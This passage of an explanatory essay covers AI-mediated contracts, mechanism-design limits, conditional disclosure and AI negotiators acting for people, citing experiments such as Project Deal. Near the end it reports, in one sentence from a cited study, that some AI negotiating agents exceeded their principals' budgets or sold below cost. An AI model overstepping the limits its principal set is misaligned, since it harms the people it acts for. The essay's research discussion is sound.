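- the prisoner's dilemma, with the standard payoffs;
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5 and the lower bidder gains at the other's expense, so that each wants to undercut the other until both reach $2;
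- a public goods game for three players, in which the players' contributions grow by half and are then shared equally;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with the other, who decides whether to share the returns.

In the contract and mediator versions, every model proposed a design. The players then voted for all the designs they approved of, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each player could still reject the winning contract or decline to delegate to the winning mediator. Each model made more than 8,000 decisions in all.

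The scores below are averages over the four games. A score of 0 means players did as well as if everyone had defected, and 1 means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated, which is the joint optimum in these games. The second column shows the results of simulating a population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection for success |
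|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, with records of past partners too | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, the models almost always defected. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, and selection removed it. With contracts, mediators or repetition, selection instead favored the models that cooperated, because they also earned more. This is encouraging for a coalition whose members will keep replacing their AI systems with more successful ones. Most of the models' written reasoning appealed to self-interest, so the cooperation did not depend on goodwill.

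Contracts' lead over mediators comes almost entirely from the public goods game, where contracts scored 0.88 and mediators 0.47 on the same scale. In the three two-player games, their scores were within 0.05 of each other. The public goods game had three players, and a mediator that cooperates only when everyone has delegated fails if even one player stays out. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often stayed out, whereas players accepted winning contracts more reliably. Such a mediator would have many more chances to fail in a large coalition.

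The quality of the proposals also varied. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Cooperation was at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did, under 94% of the proposed contracts in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, every model except Claude proposed such contracts only 50–67% of the time. One good proposal was often enough, however, and in most settings at least one design won every player's approval 70–90% of the time.

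A contract that raises the total payoff can still leave a party worse off. In the public goods game, everyone gets 1 if all defect and 1.5 if all cooperate. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 and Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Both figures varied a lot between runs, but the researchers also noticed that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" with contracts. A principal represented by such a negotiator could give up some of its own payoff to get everyone else to cooperate.

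Mediation held up best of the eight conditions, including contracts, that Ng and Shen (2026) compared in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. They simulated a market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and added up to 16 hostile agents over 200 rounds. Each agent could produce only one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. In any trade, an agent could take the other's goods and deliver nothing. Under contracts, an agent that failed to deliver paid a penalty worth twice as much as one unit of a good. Under mediation, agents could let a neutral party carry out both sides of a trade. Ng and Shen then rewrote the hostile agents' instructions six times to find the most damaging attack, which lowered honest agents' earnings by 13.3% but did not stop trade.

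Both experiments suggest that current models can use contracts and mediators, though neither shows that one is generally better than the other. In both, the simulation carried out every contract and every mediator's decision exactly as written, which someone has to do outside a simulation.

### Who enforces the agreement

People and companies usually rely on courts to enforce their contracts. Courts can interpret vague language, hear witnesses, and seize the property of a party that won't pay. But they are slow and expensive. If resolving a dispute costs $50,000, a contract worth $20,000 depends mostly on goodwill, because neither side would sue over it. Courts' power also mostly ends at a country's borders, and there may be no court with authority over a promise between two governments.

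*Smart contracts* are programs, usually on a blockchain, that execute when certain conditions are met. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider them most suitable for finance and supply chains. A smart contract can hold both sides' deposits and pay them out without anyone's permission. It works well when the program can check the condition itself, such as whether a payment arrived. If the condition is that a shipment of medicine was still good on delivery, someone has to report whether it was, and the parties have to trust that person.

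AI arbitrators might fill some of the gap between the two. Before the parties signed a contract, the arbitrator would read it, point out ambiguous terms, and explain how it would settle likely disputes. If a dispute arose, the arbitrator would collect documents and messages, question both sides, and publish a decision with its reasons. A program holding the parties' deposits would then pay the winner. The loser could pay a small fee to have the case examined again, or a larger one for a human review. If the process cost a few dollars, it would make many small agreements enforceable for the first time.

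Language models can already read contracts and weigh arguments passably well. Establishing what happened is harder when the two sides submit conflicting evidence, especially now that it is easy to fake convincing documents and photographs. Disputes over purely digital matters, such as whether software passes an agreed test, are a better place to start.

The arbitrator also has to be verifiably neutral. Attestation can show the parties which model is deciding the case, but not whether that model is biased toward the company that trained it. If both sides can run copies of the arbitrator, each can test thousands of versions of its argument and submit whichever wins most often, and the richer side could test more. Appointing several arbitrators from different developers would help, as long as they didn't all share the same weaknesses. The parties could also have AI and human arbitrators decide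 the same cases and compare the results before relying on the AI for anything important. Even then, a decision about property outside the deposits would not be enforceable unless courts recognized it.

### Events the contract did not foresee

No contract covers everything that might happen. Suppose A agrees to pay B $13 million for goods worth $16 million to A, and B has to spend $10 million on a factory that is useful only for supplying A. Each expects to gain $3 million. After B builds the factory, a new law bans the product described in the contract. B could make a legal version worth just as much, but A isn't obliged to buy it. They have to negotiate again, and B has already spent its $10 million. If they split the $16 million evenly, B gets $8 million and loses $2 million overall.

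Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. If B foresees the risk, it may never build the factory, and the whole $6 million gain is lost. A unified rival would not face this problem, because it would own both the factory and the business that uses it.

AI systems could reduce the problem by thinking through many more contingencies than a human lawyer has time for. The parties could also instruct an arbitrator to fill any gap with the terms they would probably have agreed on at the start. In this example, that would mean keeping the price at $13 million. But the more a contract leaves to an arbitrator's judgment, the more the parties have to trust the arbitrator, and the harder it is to predict what they have agreed to.

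Better drafting may never remove all of the loss. Ng and Shen cite a theorem by Huang and colleagues, which implies that when contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what self-interested agents achieve and the best they could achieve together. Agents that give some weight to the group's welfare can close it. This remedy is awkward for aligned systems, because a principal would have to want its AI system to care about other people's interests as well as the principal's.

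### Actions nobody else can observe

A contract can't attach a payment to something the enforcer can't see. Suppose an architect and a builder put up a house together and the roof leaks. They may both know whose fault it was, but an outsider who sees only the leak can't tell bad design from bad workmanship or bad luck. The same problem arises when AI systems do research together.

The parties can instead contract on results. In Willis and colleagues' scheme, each player agrees in advance to give the others a fixed share of whatever it earns. Nobody then has to establish who cooperated. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If each keeps a fraction *s* of its payoff and hands over the rest, cooperating changes a player's own total by

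2(1 − *s*) − *s* = 2 − 3*s*.

This is positive when *s* is below 2/3, so each player has to give away more than a third of its payoff.

That calculation assumes that the players share their costs as well as their earnings, but effort is often a cost that no one else can measure. If each player bears its own cost and they share only what they receive, cooperating changes a player's total by 2(1 − *s*) − 1, so each has to give away more than half of what it receives for cooperating to raise their totals.

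Willis and colleagues show that players in a group of *n* can always solve a dilemma of this type by keeping 1/*n* of their payoffs and dividing the rest equally among the others. Each player then receives an equal share of the total and so wants it to be as large as possible. Often they can keep more. In one three-player game, where each cooperator benefits both of the others, players can keep up to 60%. In another, where each cooperator benefits only one neighbor, they can keep up to 75% if they share only with the player whose choice affects them. In some larger groups, though, members would have to share almost all of their payoffs. Their finances would then be nearly those of a single agent, but each principal would keep its own values and AI system.

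A mediator avoids the problem when the parties can hand over the action completely, as with a vote, a bid or a payment. It can't help with effort, because the party doing the work still decides how hard to try.

### Stakes larger than any deposit

A penalty deters a party from breaking a contract only if it exceeds the gain from doing so, and a party can't lose more than it has. Ordinary enforcement therefore can't secure the most important agreements. If breaking a treaty would give A permanent control over B, no deposit that A could afford is likely to deter A.

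Sometimes the parties can divide a large deal into small ones. Suppose A and B want to exchange $100 million of goods, and each can afford a deposit of only $1.1 million. They can trade in 100 installments of $1 million. Whoever keeps a delivery without paying for it gains $1 million but loses the $1.1 million deposit, so cheating loses money even on the last installment. Matsushima (2002), in *Finitely Repeated Games with Small Side Payments*, proves more generally that players who repeat a game a limited number of times can sustain efficient play even if the contract can make them pay only very small amounts, provided the asset they put under the contract earns interest. Geffner and colleagues compare their small promises to disarmament talks, in which countries give up weapons gradually so that neither side is ever exposed to a sudden attack.

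This approach fails when a single step is decisive. A country can dismantle its missiles one at a time, but a company that has sent a rival the weights of its best model can't get them back. It also fails if the parties can't tell which step will be decisive, which could easily happen when AI capabilities are advancing quickly.

The remaining option is an enforcer powerful enough to punish any member of the coalition, however much that member stands to gain by breaking the agreement. Such an enforcer could also rob any member, so the members would need a way to restrain it. They could require several members to approve each use of its power, but then a few members could protect a friend by withholding approval.

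## Private information and what mechanism design can achieve

Even with a perfect enforcer, a coalition would miss some good deals, because each member knows things about its own position that the others don't and can often gain by misstating them.

Suppose A owns a dataset that B wants to buy. Selling it would cost A some business, and owning it would earn B some. Each knows its own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1 million. They agree to report their figures and, if B's report is higher than A's, to trade at the price halfway between the two. If A is honest and the dataset is worth $600,000 to B, B does best to report only $400,000. This cuts the chance of a trade from 60% to 40%, but B pays less when they do trade, and its expected gain rises from $90,000 to $120,000. A has the same reason to overstate its cost. So they sometimes fail to trade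 even though the dataset is worth more to B than to A.

Better enforcement wouldn't help here, because nobody has broken a contract. A unified rival would compare the two figures, because its copies have nothing to gain by misleading each other.

### Why some worthwhile trades fail

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the parties' reports into decisions and payments. It is *incentive compatible* if no party gains by misreporting when the others are honest. Economists usually ask for two more properties. *Voluntary participation* means each party, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by walking away. *Budget balance* means the parties' payments add up to zero, so the mechanism needs no outside money.

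The *revelation principle* makes it possible to assess all bargaining procedures at once. Any procedure, together with the parties' equilibrium strategies, can be replaced by a coordinator to whom each party confidentially reports its value. The coordinator works out what each party would have done in the original procedure and carries out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if its value were different, so its strategy would not have been an equilibrium. Every procedure therefore has an incentive-compatible equivalent, in which honest reporting is an equilibrium and produces the same results. If no incentive-compatible mechanism can reach an outcome, neither people nor AI negotiators can reach it by bargaining, however skilled they are.

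Myerson and Satterthwaite used this principle in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) to prove that A and B cannot avoid the loss. Their theorem covers one seller with one indivisible object, and one buyer. Each knows only its own valuation, the two valuations are independent, and both parties care only about their average gains. Each valuation can fall anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap, so either party might value the object more. Under these conditions, no mechanism that is incentive compatible, voluntary and budget balanced can produce a trade exactly when the buyer values the object more.

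One way to make both sides honest is to have B pay A's reported cost while A receives B's reported value. Neither can improve its own price by lying, and each gets the whole gain from the trade. But if the dataset costs A $400,000 and is worth $600,000 to B, then B pays $400,000, A receives $600,000, and someone else has to supply the other $200,000. Over all pairs of figures, the subsidy averages about $167,000, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no mechanism can secure every worthwhile trade with a smaller average subsidy.

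To find the best result without a subsidy, measure everything in millions of dollars and let *d* be B's value minus A's cost. For *d* between 0 and 1, the probability density is 1 − *d*. If A and B traded whenever *d* was positive, their average gain would be

∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6.

The best possible mechanism has them trade only when *d* is at least 1/4, which gives

∫ from 1/4 to 1 of *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 9/64,

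or about 84% of the possible gain. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

No more elaborate procedure does better on average than a simple game in which both sides name a price at the same time and, if B's is higher, trade at the average. In equilibrium, A asks for two-thirds of its cost plus $250,000, and B offers two-thirds of its value plus about $83,000. When the dataset costs A $400,000 and is worth $600,000 to B, A asks for about $517,000 and B offers about $483,000, so they don't trade and lose a gain of $200,000.

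| Arrangement | When A and B trade | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside subsidy averaging 1/6 | Value exceeds cost | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best mechanism without a subsidy | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Cost is below 1/2 and value is above it | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker that maximizes its own profit | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

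A and B can trade only through the broker in the last row. The broker restricts trade to widen its margin and keeps half of the gain that remains. A company that ran the only AI marketplace could do the same, even if its software never lied to anyone.

How much the parties lose depends on what they know about each other. If everyone knows that A's cost is below $400,000 and B's value is above $500,000, a price of $450,000 always works. There can also be no loss when the ranges overlap. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a price of 2 brings about every worthwhile trade. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) shows that in a broad class of cases, those where the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, private information eliminates at most half of the possible gains.

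The errors also tend to favor the status quo. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, extend the theorem and find that the most efficient mechanism always has this bias when private information is spread evenly over a range. A coalition whose members must bargain over every change may therefore adapt more slowly than a unified rival.

### Projects that need everyone's consent

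The problem gets much worse when a large group has to make one decision together. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision to which everyone must agree. They prove that, under mild conditions, the probability that the group goes ahead when doing so is efficient falls to zero as the group grows. They give an example where this happens even though everyone knows that going ahead is efficient.

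In one example, a project costs $40 per member and is worth between $0 and $100 to each, with every amount equally likely. With 100 members, the project is worth more than it costs over 99.9% of the time. But any one member's reported value is very unlikely to decide whether the project goes ahead, so members with high values are tempted to report low ones and pay less. To keep reports honest, the mechanism has to let members keep part of their gain, so it can raise an average of only 2*v* − 100 dollars from a member whose value is *v*. This averages $0 across members, so the group can pay for the project only when it has unusually many members with high values.

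We can put an upper bound on how often that happens. For *n* members, the total the mechanism can raise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 57.7√*n*. If we count negative totals as 0, the average is at most half the standard deviation, or about 28.9√*n*. The project costs 40*n*, so the probability of funding it is at most 28.9√*n*/(40*n*), or about 0.72/√*n*. This bound is 7% for 100 members and 0.7% for 10,000, and the true probabilities are lower.

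*Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* (Dearden, 1997) lists the conditions behind this result: private and independent valuations, voluntary contributions, a balanced budget, and no way to exclude anyone from the benefits. Relaxing a condition can rescue the project, though sometimes at great expense. If the budget doesn't have to balance, an outside funder would have to cover the cost minus the sum of the lowest possible valuations, which in this example is the whole cost. If contributions don't have to be voluntary, a majority could impose the project on everyone, but in a large group the minority would have to pay extreme charges.

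Excluding people who won't pay works much better when the total cost is fixed. If a project costs $10,000, 10,000 members with the same range of values can fund it with a fee of about $1.01, which keeps out only 1% of them. Dearden proves that an auction-like mechanism of this kind approaches full efficiency as the group grows. Exclusion suits shared software or research, but not defense against a unified rival, because stopping the rival protects nonmembers too.

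### Ways around the theorems

Compulsory participation also removes the loss in trades between two parties. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite a mechanism by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that is efficient, incentive compatible and budget balanced, but some parties expect to lose from it once they know their own values. Coalition members could sign up to such a mechanism before they know what deals will come along, when each can expect to gain over time. An enforcer would then have to stop them from leaving whenever a deal looked bad.

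More traders also help, provided they are exchanging ordinary goods. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites several papers showing that markets approach full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Adding participants has the opposite effect on a joint project. The difference is that a buyer who bids too low in a market loses the goods to someone else. Large coalitions should therefore do much better at trading among themselves than at making unanimous decisions.

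Initial ownership also affects whether efficient trade is possible. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* shows that partners who jointly own an asset can transfer it to whichever of them values it most, as long as none of them owns too large a share. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two parties and two different assets. Suppose A and B each own a dataset, and the two are worth more together than separately. Full efficiency is then possible, because whoever completes the pair may be willing to pay far more than the other needs to give up its half. Full efficiency is impossible if the datasets are substitutes, so that owning one makes the other less valuable. These results are reversed if A owns both datasets at the start.

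Combining many decisions may be the most promising way for AI systems to overcome the incentive to misreport private information. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) gives an example in which a buyer's valuation of each item is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If a buyer and a seller bargain over 100 such items, the mechanism requires the buyer to report each of the five values exactly 20 times, so the buyer can't understate everything. Reporting a low value for an item it wants badly means reporting a high value for one it cares less about, so the buyer does best to report as honestly as the quota allows.

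The quota forces some false reports, because a buyer rarely values exactly 20 items at each level. Even a buyer who tries to be honest has to misreport about 8 of 100 items on average, but only about 80 of 10,000. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) later loosened the theorem's limit on false reports, but the fraction of false reports still shrinks to zero as the number of decisions grows.

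AI systems that make thousands of routine trades could use quotas like this. But the decisions have to be similar and independent, and the parties need to know how often each valuation should come up. A buyer who persuades everyone at the start that it seldom values anything highly gets a favorable quota for every later trade. Quotas also don't help with a single decision that matters more than all the others, such as whether to merge two companies.

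### Inspecting values instead of asking for them

These theorems assume that nobody can check a reported valuation. If B's AI system decides what to buy using a valuation that A can inspect, A doesn't have to rely on B's report. If A's valuation can be verified too, they could agree to trade at the price halfway between the two. They would then make every worthwhile trade and share the gain equally, with no subsidy.

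The parties have to agree on a pricing rule before the seller learns what B would pay. Otherwise, a seller who learns that B would pay $900,000 can ask for $899,000. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies settings like this, in which a party whose private information becomes known gets terms no better than walking away. It finds that being able to disclose evidence can make that party worse off in some equilibria. This can happen, for example, when buyers with low values prove them to get a better price, because sellers then assume that anyone who stays silent has a high value.

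Some parties would rather not be inspected even if the rule is fair. In the example above, if the dataset is worth $1 million to B, B expects to gain about $281,000 from the game in which both sides name prices, but only $250,000 if both figures are verified and the price is set halfway between them. Buyers with values above about $854,000 do better with secrecy, although inspection raises the total expected gain. Getting everyone to agree to inspection is easier before they know their values.

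### Disclosure on conditions

Inspection may also reveal more than the deal requires. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate this with two countries disputing territory. Suppose, using invented figures, that the territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each country 10. Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, and country 1 thinks country 2 is 90% likely to be weak. A weak country 2 would accept 10, while a strong one would want 70. Country 1 does best to offer 10, so there is war whenever country 2 is strong.

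A strong country 2 could prove its strength by inviting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would not launch a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. If it knew the location, it would attack. So a strong country 2 refuses the inspection, and the countries fight a war that reduces their combined payoff by 20.

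DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each party submits a program that can read the other's. Country 2's program admits the inspectors only if country 1's program commits country 1 to a peaceful settlement and no sneak attack. If country 1 submits any other program, it learns nothing and country 2 acts as if there were no deal. In larger groups, members who keep to the plan share information with one another and use it to punish anyone who doesn't.

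They prove a folk theorem for these programs. Any outcome, including any efficient one, can be an equilibrium if it gives every party at least what it could secure while the others punish it. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, which did not allow for verifiable disclosure, covered only incentive-compatible outcomes. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result no longer applies, because the parties verify information instead of relying on reports.

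The programs in this theorem cooperate only with specific other programs, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also offer a version based on Oesterheld's simulating program. With probability ε, this program discloses its private information and cooperates unconditionally. The most a player can gain by cheating is (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 0.01. Cooper and colleagues point out that this version assumes the programs can observe each other's randomization probabilities and allows only a restricted range of policies.

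*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical for agents, and that their commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that sharing code can also let B read A's secrets before agreeing to anything. To prevent this, A could keep its private data separate from the code that determines its strategy. Alternatively, both sides could put copies of their agents in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other in full but report only what each side had agreed to do and disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that when they wrote, neither institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment abilities that their framework requires.

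### Intermediaries that forget

Country 1's inspectors could still remember the weak point after the settlement expired. It would be safer for the countries to hire an AI auditor that answers only the questions they have agreed on. It would examine country 2's forces, ask for any records that seemed missing, and report whether the country was strong and whether the auditor had seen enough to be sure. It would then delete everything else. Companies could use the same method to prove that they are solvent without disclosing their accounts, or that their suppliers meet certain standards without naming the suppliers.

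*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes agents that can commit to forgetting what they have learned, for example by running on hardware that supports attestation. This could solve a problem with selling information that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified. A buyer wants to examine a secret before paying for it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. If the buyer's agent examines the secret in protected hardware and forgets it unless the buyer pays, the seller can safely show it. The arrangement is only as secure as the hardware, and Schlegel and Sun note that attackers have extracted data from such hardware through side channels. It also fails if the buyer has a hidden copy of the agent that remembers the secret.

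Forgetting doesn't always benefit both sides. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a shop sells to the same customer on two days, and the customer's daily valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A shop that remembers charges 0.3 on the first day and doubles the price on the second if the customer buys. Customers foresee this and hold back from buying, so the shop earns only 0.45 on average. If the shop can prove that it forgets, it charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average. But the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, so their combined gain falls from 0.775 to 0.75.

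Confidentiality alone doesn't get around Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem either. The coordinator in the revelation principle already keeps every report secret, and A and B still reach at most 84% of the possible gain. An AI intermediary does better only if it can check what they tell it, and they are more willing to let it check if it keeps what it learns secret.

Even a brief verdict can leak information. If the intermediary sets the price halfway between cost and value, B can work out A's cost by doubling the price and subtracting its own value. A price drawn at random between the two figures gives each side the same average gain and reveals less. Repeated questions can also leak information, since ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one number from 1,000. The parties therefore have to agree on which questions the intermediary will answer and how many.

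Sometimes the rules themselves are secret, for example if A's pricing rule would reveal A's costs. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a protocol in which the mechanism's operator commits to hidden rules and proves, without revealing them, that the rules are incentive compatible and that nobody loses by taking part. The operator also proves that the outcome follows from those rules.

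Information the intermediary gives both sides may help neither if their interests are completely opposed. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give the example of two players searching for a treasure in one of two places. If both go to the right place, they split it. If only one player learns the location, that player can expect three-quarters of the treasure, but if an AI tells both, each gets half, just as before. They also describe a game in which telling both players part of what the AI knows helps one of them, but telling them everything does not.

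### What the principal still hides

Inspecting an agent reveals what the agent believes, but the principal may have told it something false. If B tells its agent that the dataset is worth $400,000 when it is worth $600,000, the agent can sincerely report the lower value and pass every inspection. What B tells its agent then plays the same role as a report to the coordinator, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies again. B may also know something it never told the agent, such as that another supplier is about to make an offer.

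An intermediary could interview B directly, but B could rehearse its answers on a copy of the intermediary. B could also train several purchasing agents and show A only the one with the lowest valuation. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyzes a similar problem, in which a sender commits to a public test but can then privately run more tests and choose which results to show. The sender does worse than it would if everyone knew there were no extra tests, provided that the receiver is unsure enough how many the sender can run and the sender could gain from showing only some of the results.

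Evidence that B created before it had a reason to mislead A is harder to fake. An auditor could estimate the dataset's value from B's past sales, earlier purchases and production records, and compare these with the records of B's customers. If the two sides' information is related, a mechanism can also check each side's report against the other's. In theory, this can remove most of the loss from private information when the parties don't mind taking large risks. These methods should work fairly well for a factory's costs or a data center's spare capacity. They work much less well for how strongly a person cares about a forest or a religious site, because there may be no records and the person may not know the answer in advance.

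Even complete information would not settle how A and B share their gains. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe AI assistants that know exactly how much each principal values each meeting time and can still fail to agree on a time.

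## AI negotiators acting for people

Members of a large coalition would have far more possible deals with one another than they would have time to negotiate themselves. They could hand most of this work to *AI negotiators*, AI systems that bargain on their principals' behalf.

In one design, each principal briefs its negotiator openly, including about things the principal would never tell the other side. The negotiator reads the principal's documents and asks about anything unclear. It then bargains with the other side's negotiator, either directly or through a neutral system that both principals trust. The neutral system can receive private information from each side without passing it on, and it searches for terms that both would accept. During the bargaining, each negotiator checks with its principal if something important comes up and it isn't sure what the principal would want. It then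 takes the resulting proposal back to the principal, explains why it would be hard to get more, and asks for approval.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies to anything the neutral system can't check, so principals will sometimes gain by misleading it unless it gives up some deals that would benefit both sides. Designers can try to ensure that lying rarely helps, or that principals can't easily tell when it would.

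A briefing must include limits as well as wishes. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI negotiators, each principal sets a level at which the negotiator can accept an offer without asking and a limit it must never go past. In 28% of the test situations, the negotiator also needs the principal's consent to share certain documents, and in 47% it must not mention one sensitive fact that would be tempting to bring up. The negotiator faces opponents such as insurers, landlords and recruiters, and has at most ten turns, including any questions to the principal.

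### The hope for cheaper bargaining

In 1937 Coase argued that companies exist largely because using a market has costs. Buyers and sellers have to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side keeps its word. A company avoids some of these *transaction costs* by telling its employees what to do instead of bargaining with them over every task. A coalition's unified rival avoids nearly all of these costs, so the coalition would become more competitive if its members could bargain with lower transaction costs.

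Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do much of the work of negotiating at very low cost. Suppose two firms could gain $150 in total from a deal, but negotiating it would take $100 of each side's time. They won't negotiate, because it would cost them $200 in total. If AI agents can negotiate the deal for $1 a side, the firms together gain $148. An agent can also bargain with many parties at once and continue for months, because its time has no better use.

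Agents that are cheap to run could also make some well-known mechanisms practical for the first time. For example, economists have known since 1962 how to match workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. But the method requires everyone to rank their options, which is impractical for a person facing thousands of jobs. An agent could produce the ranking from a few paragraphs about what its principal likes. Agents could also ask questions that people avoid for fear of what asking would reveal. If both sides commit their agents to asking every question the law allows, an applicant can learn about parental leave without hinting at plans to have a child. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* bases a positive vision of society with advanced AI on similar hopes.

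Shahidi and colleagues don't claim that markets full of agents will be efficient. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right person. Prices for the same product still differ widely, partly because sellers make them hard to compare, although many economists once expected the internet to make them converge. Sellers could also make prices hard for agents to compare. A platform might also require customers to use its own agent, which could steer them toward whatever is most profitable for the platform.

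Easy conversation between pairs of agents also isn't enough once there are many agents. Imas and Krishnan gave several language model agents one good each and assigned each agent a different good to get. When 8 to 12 agents could only barter, fewer than half of the transactions succeeded. A central planner helped slightly, and letting agents issue IOUs didn't help much. When the researchers introduced money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers, every agent got the good it was assigned to get. They assumed that the exchange worked perfectly, so the result probably overstates how well a real one would do. Still, it suggests that a coalition needs common prices and a payment system as well as good negotiators.

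### A market run by AI negotiators

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested full delegation with real belongings. In December 2025, the language model Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each participant got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel. They couldn't consult the participants or ask for their approval.

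Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and didn't tell participants which one would count. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The version that counted was all-Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

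Opus got better prices than Haiku. Anthropic estimates that, among the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly 12–13%. One buyer got a broken folding bike from the same seller for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

A price gap only moves money from one person to another, so it doesn't reduce the total gain. But Opus users also completed about two more deals each, so weaker agents may have missed some worthwhile trades.

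The people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Coalition members in the same position wouldn't know to ask for a better negotiator, and small losses on thousands of deals could add up to a large transfer of wealth.

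Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

The setting was easy because the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, the stakes were low, and nobody had much reason to cheat. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found more serious failures when agents bargained over electronics, vehicles and houses. Some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers' agents sold below cost. Other negotiations became repetitive and never reached an agreement. The models in that experiment are now old, but the weakest agents people use may not be much better.

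### Comparing agents with people and with theory

Prices in a market like Project Deal show who did better, but not how much everyone together could have gained. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colors. The players take turns proposing swaps, with nine proposals in total, and each player earns the increase in the value of its chips. Because the researchers knew every value, they could calculate the largest total gain possible without making anyone worse off.

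Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people to play the game in groups of three, then had AI systems play from the same starting positions. Some AI groups used the language models GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Others used a *Bayesian* agent, a program the researchers wrote for this game. The agent starts with a probability for every set of values the other players might have, and rules out sets that don't fit the acceptances and rejections it sees. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, taking into account the chance that someone accepts.

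The Bayesian agents achieved 74–80% of the possible gain, depending on how many colors were in play. People and GPT-4o achieved 54–69%, and Gemini 42–45%. Even the Bayesian agents missed at least a fifth of the gain, although no group needed courts or commitments because the software carried out every trade.

People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, which seemed fair. GPT-4o often offered several chips for one, sometimes making itself worse off. Other copies of GPT-4o accepted most of these offers, but the trades used up chips early that the players could have traded for more later. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and got many refusals. Each kind of player traded only with its own kind, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a generous model faced a demanding one, though the generous model's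 principal would probably do badly.

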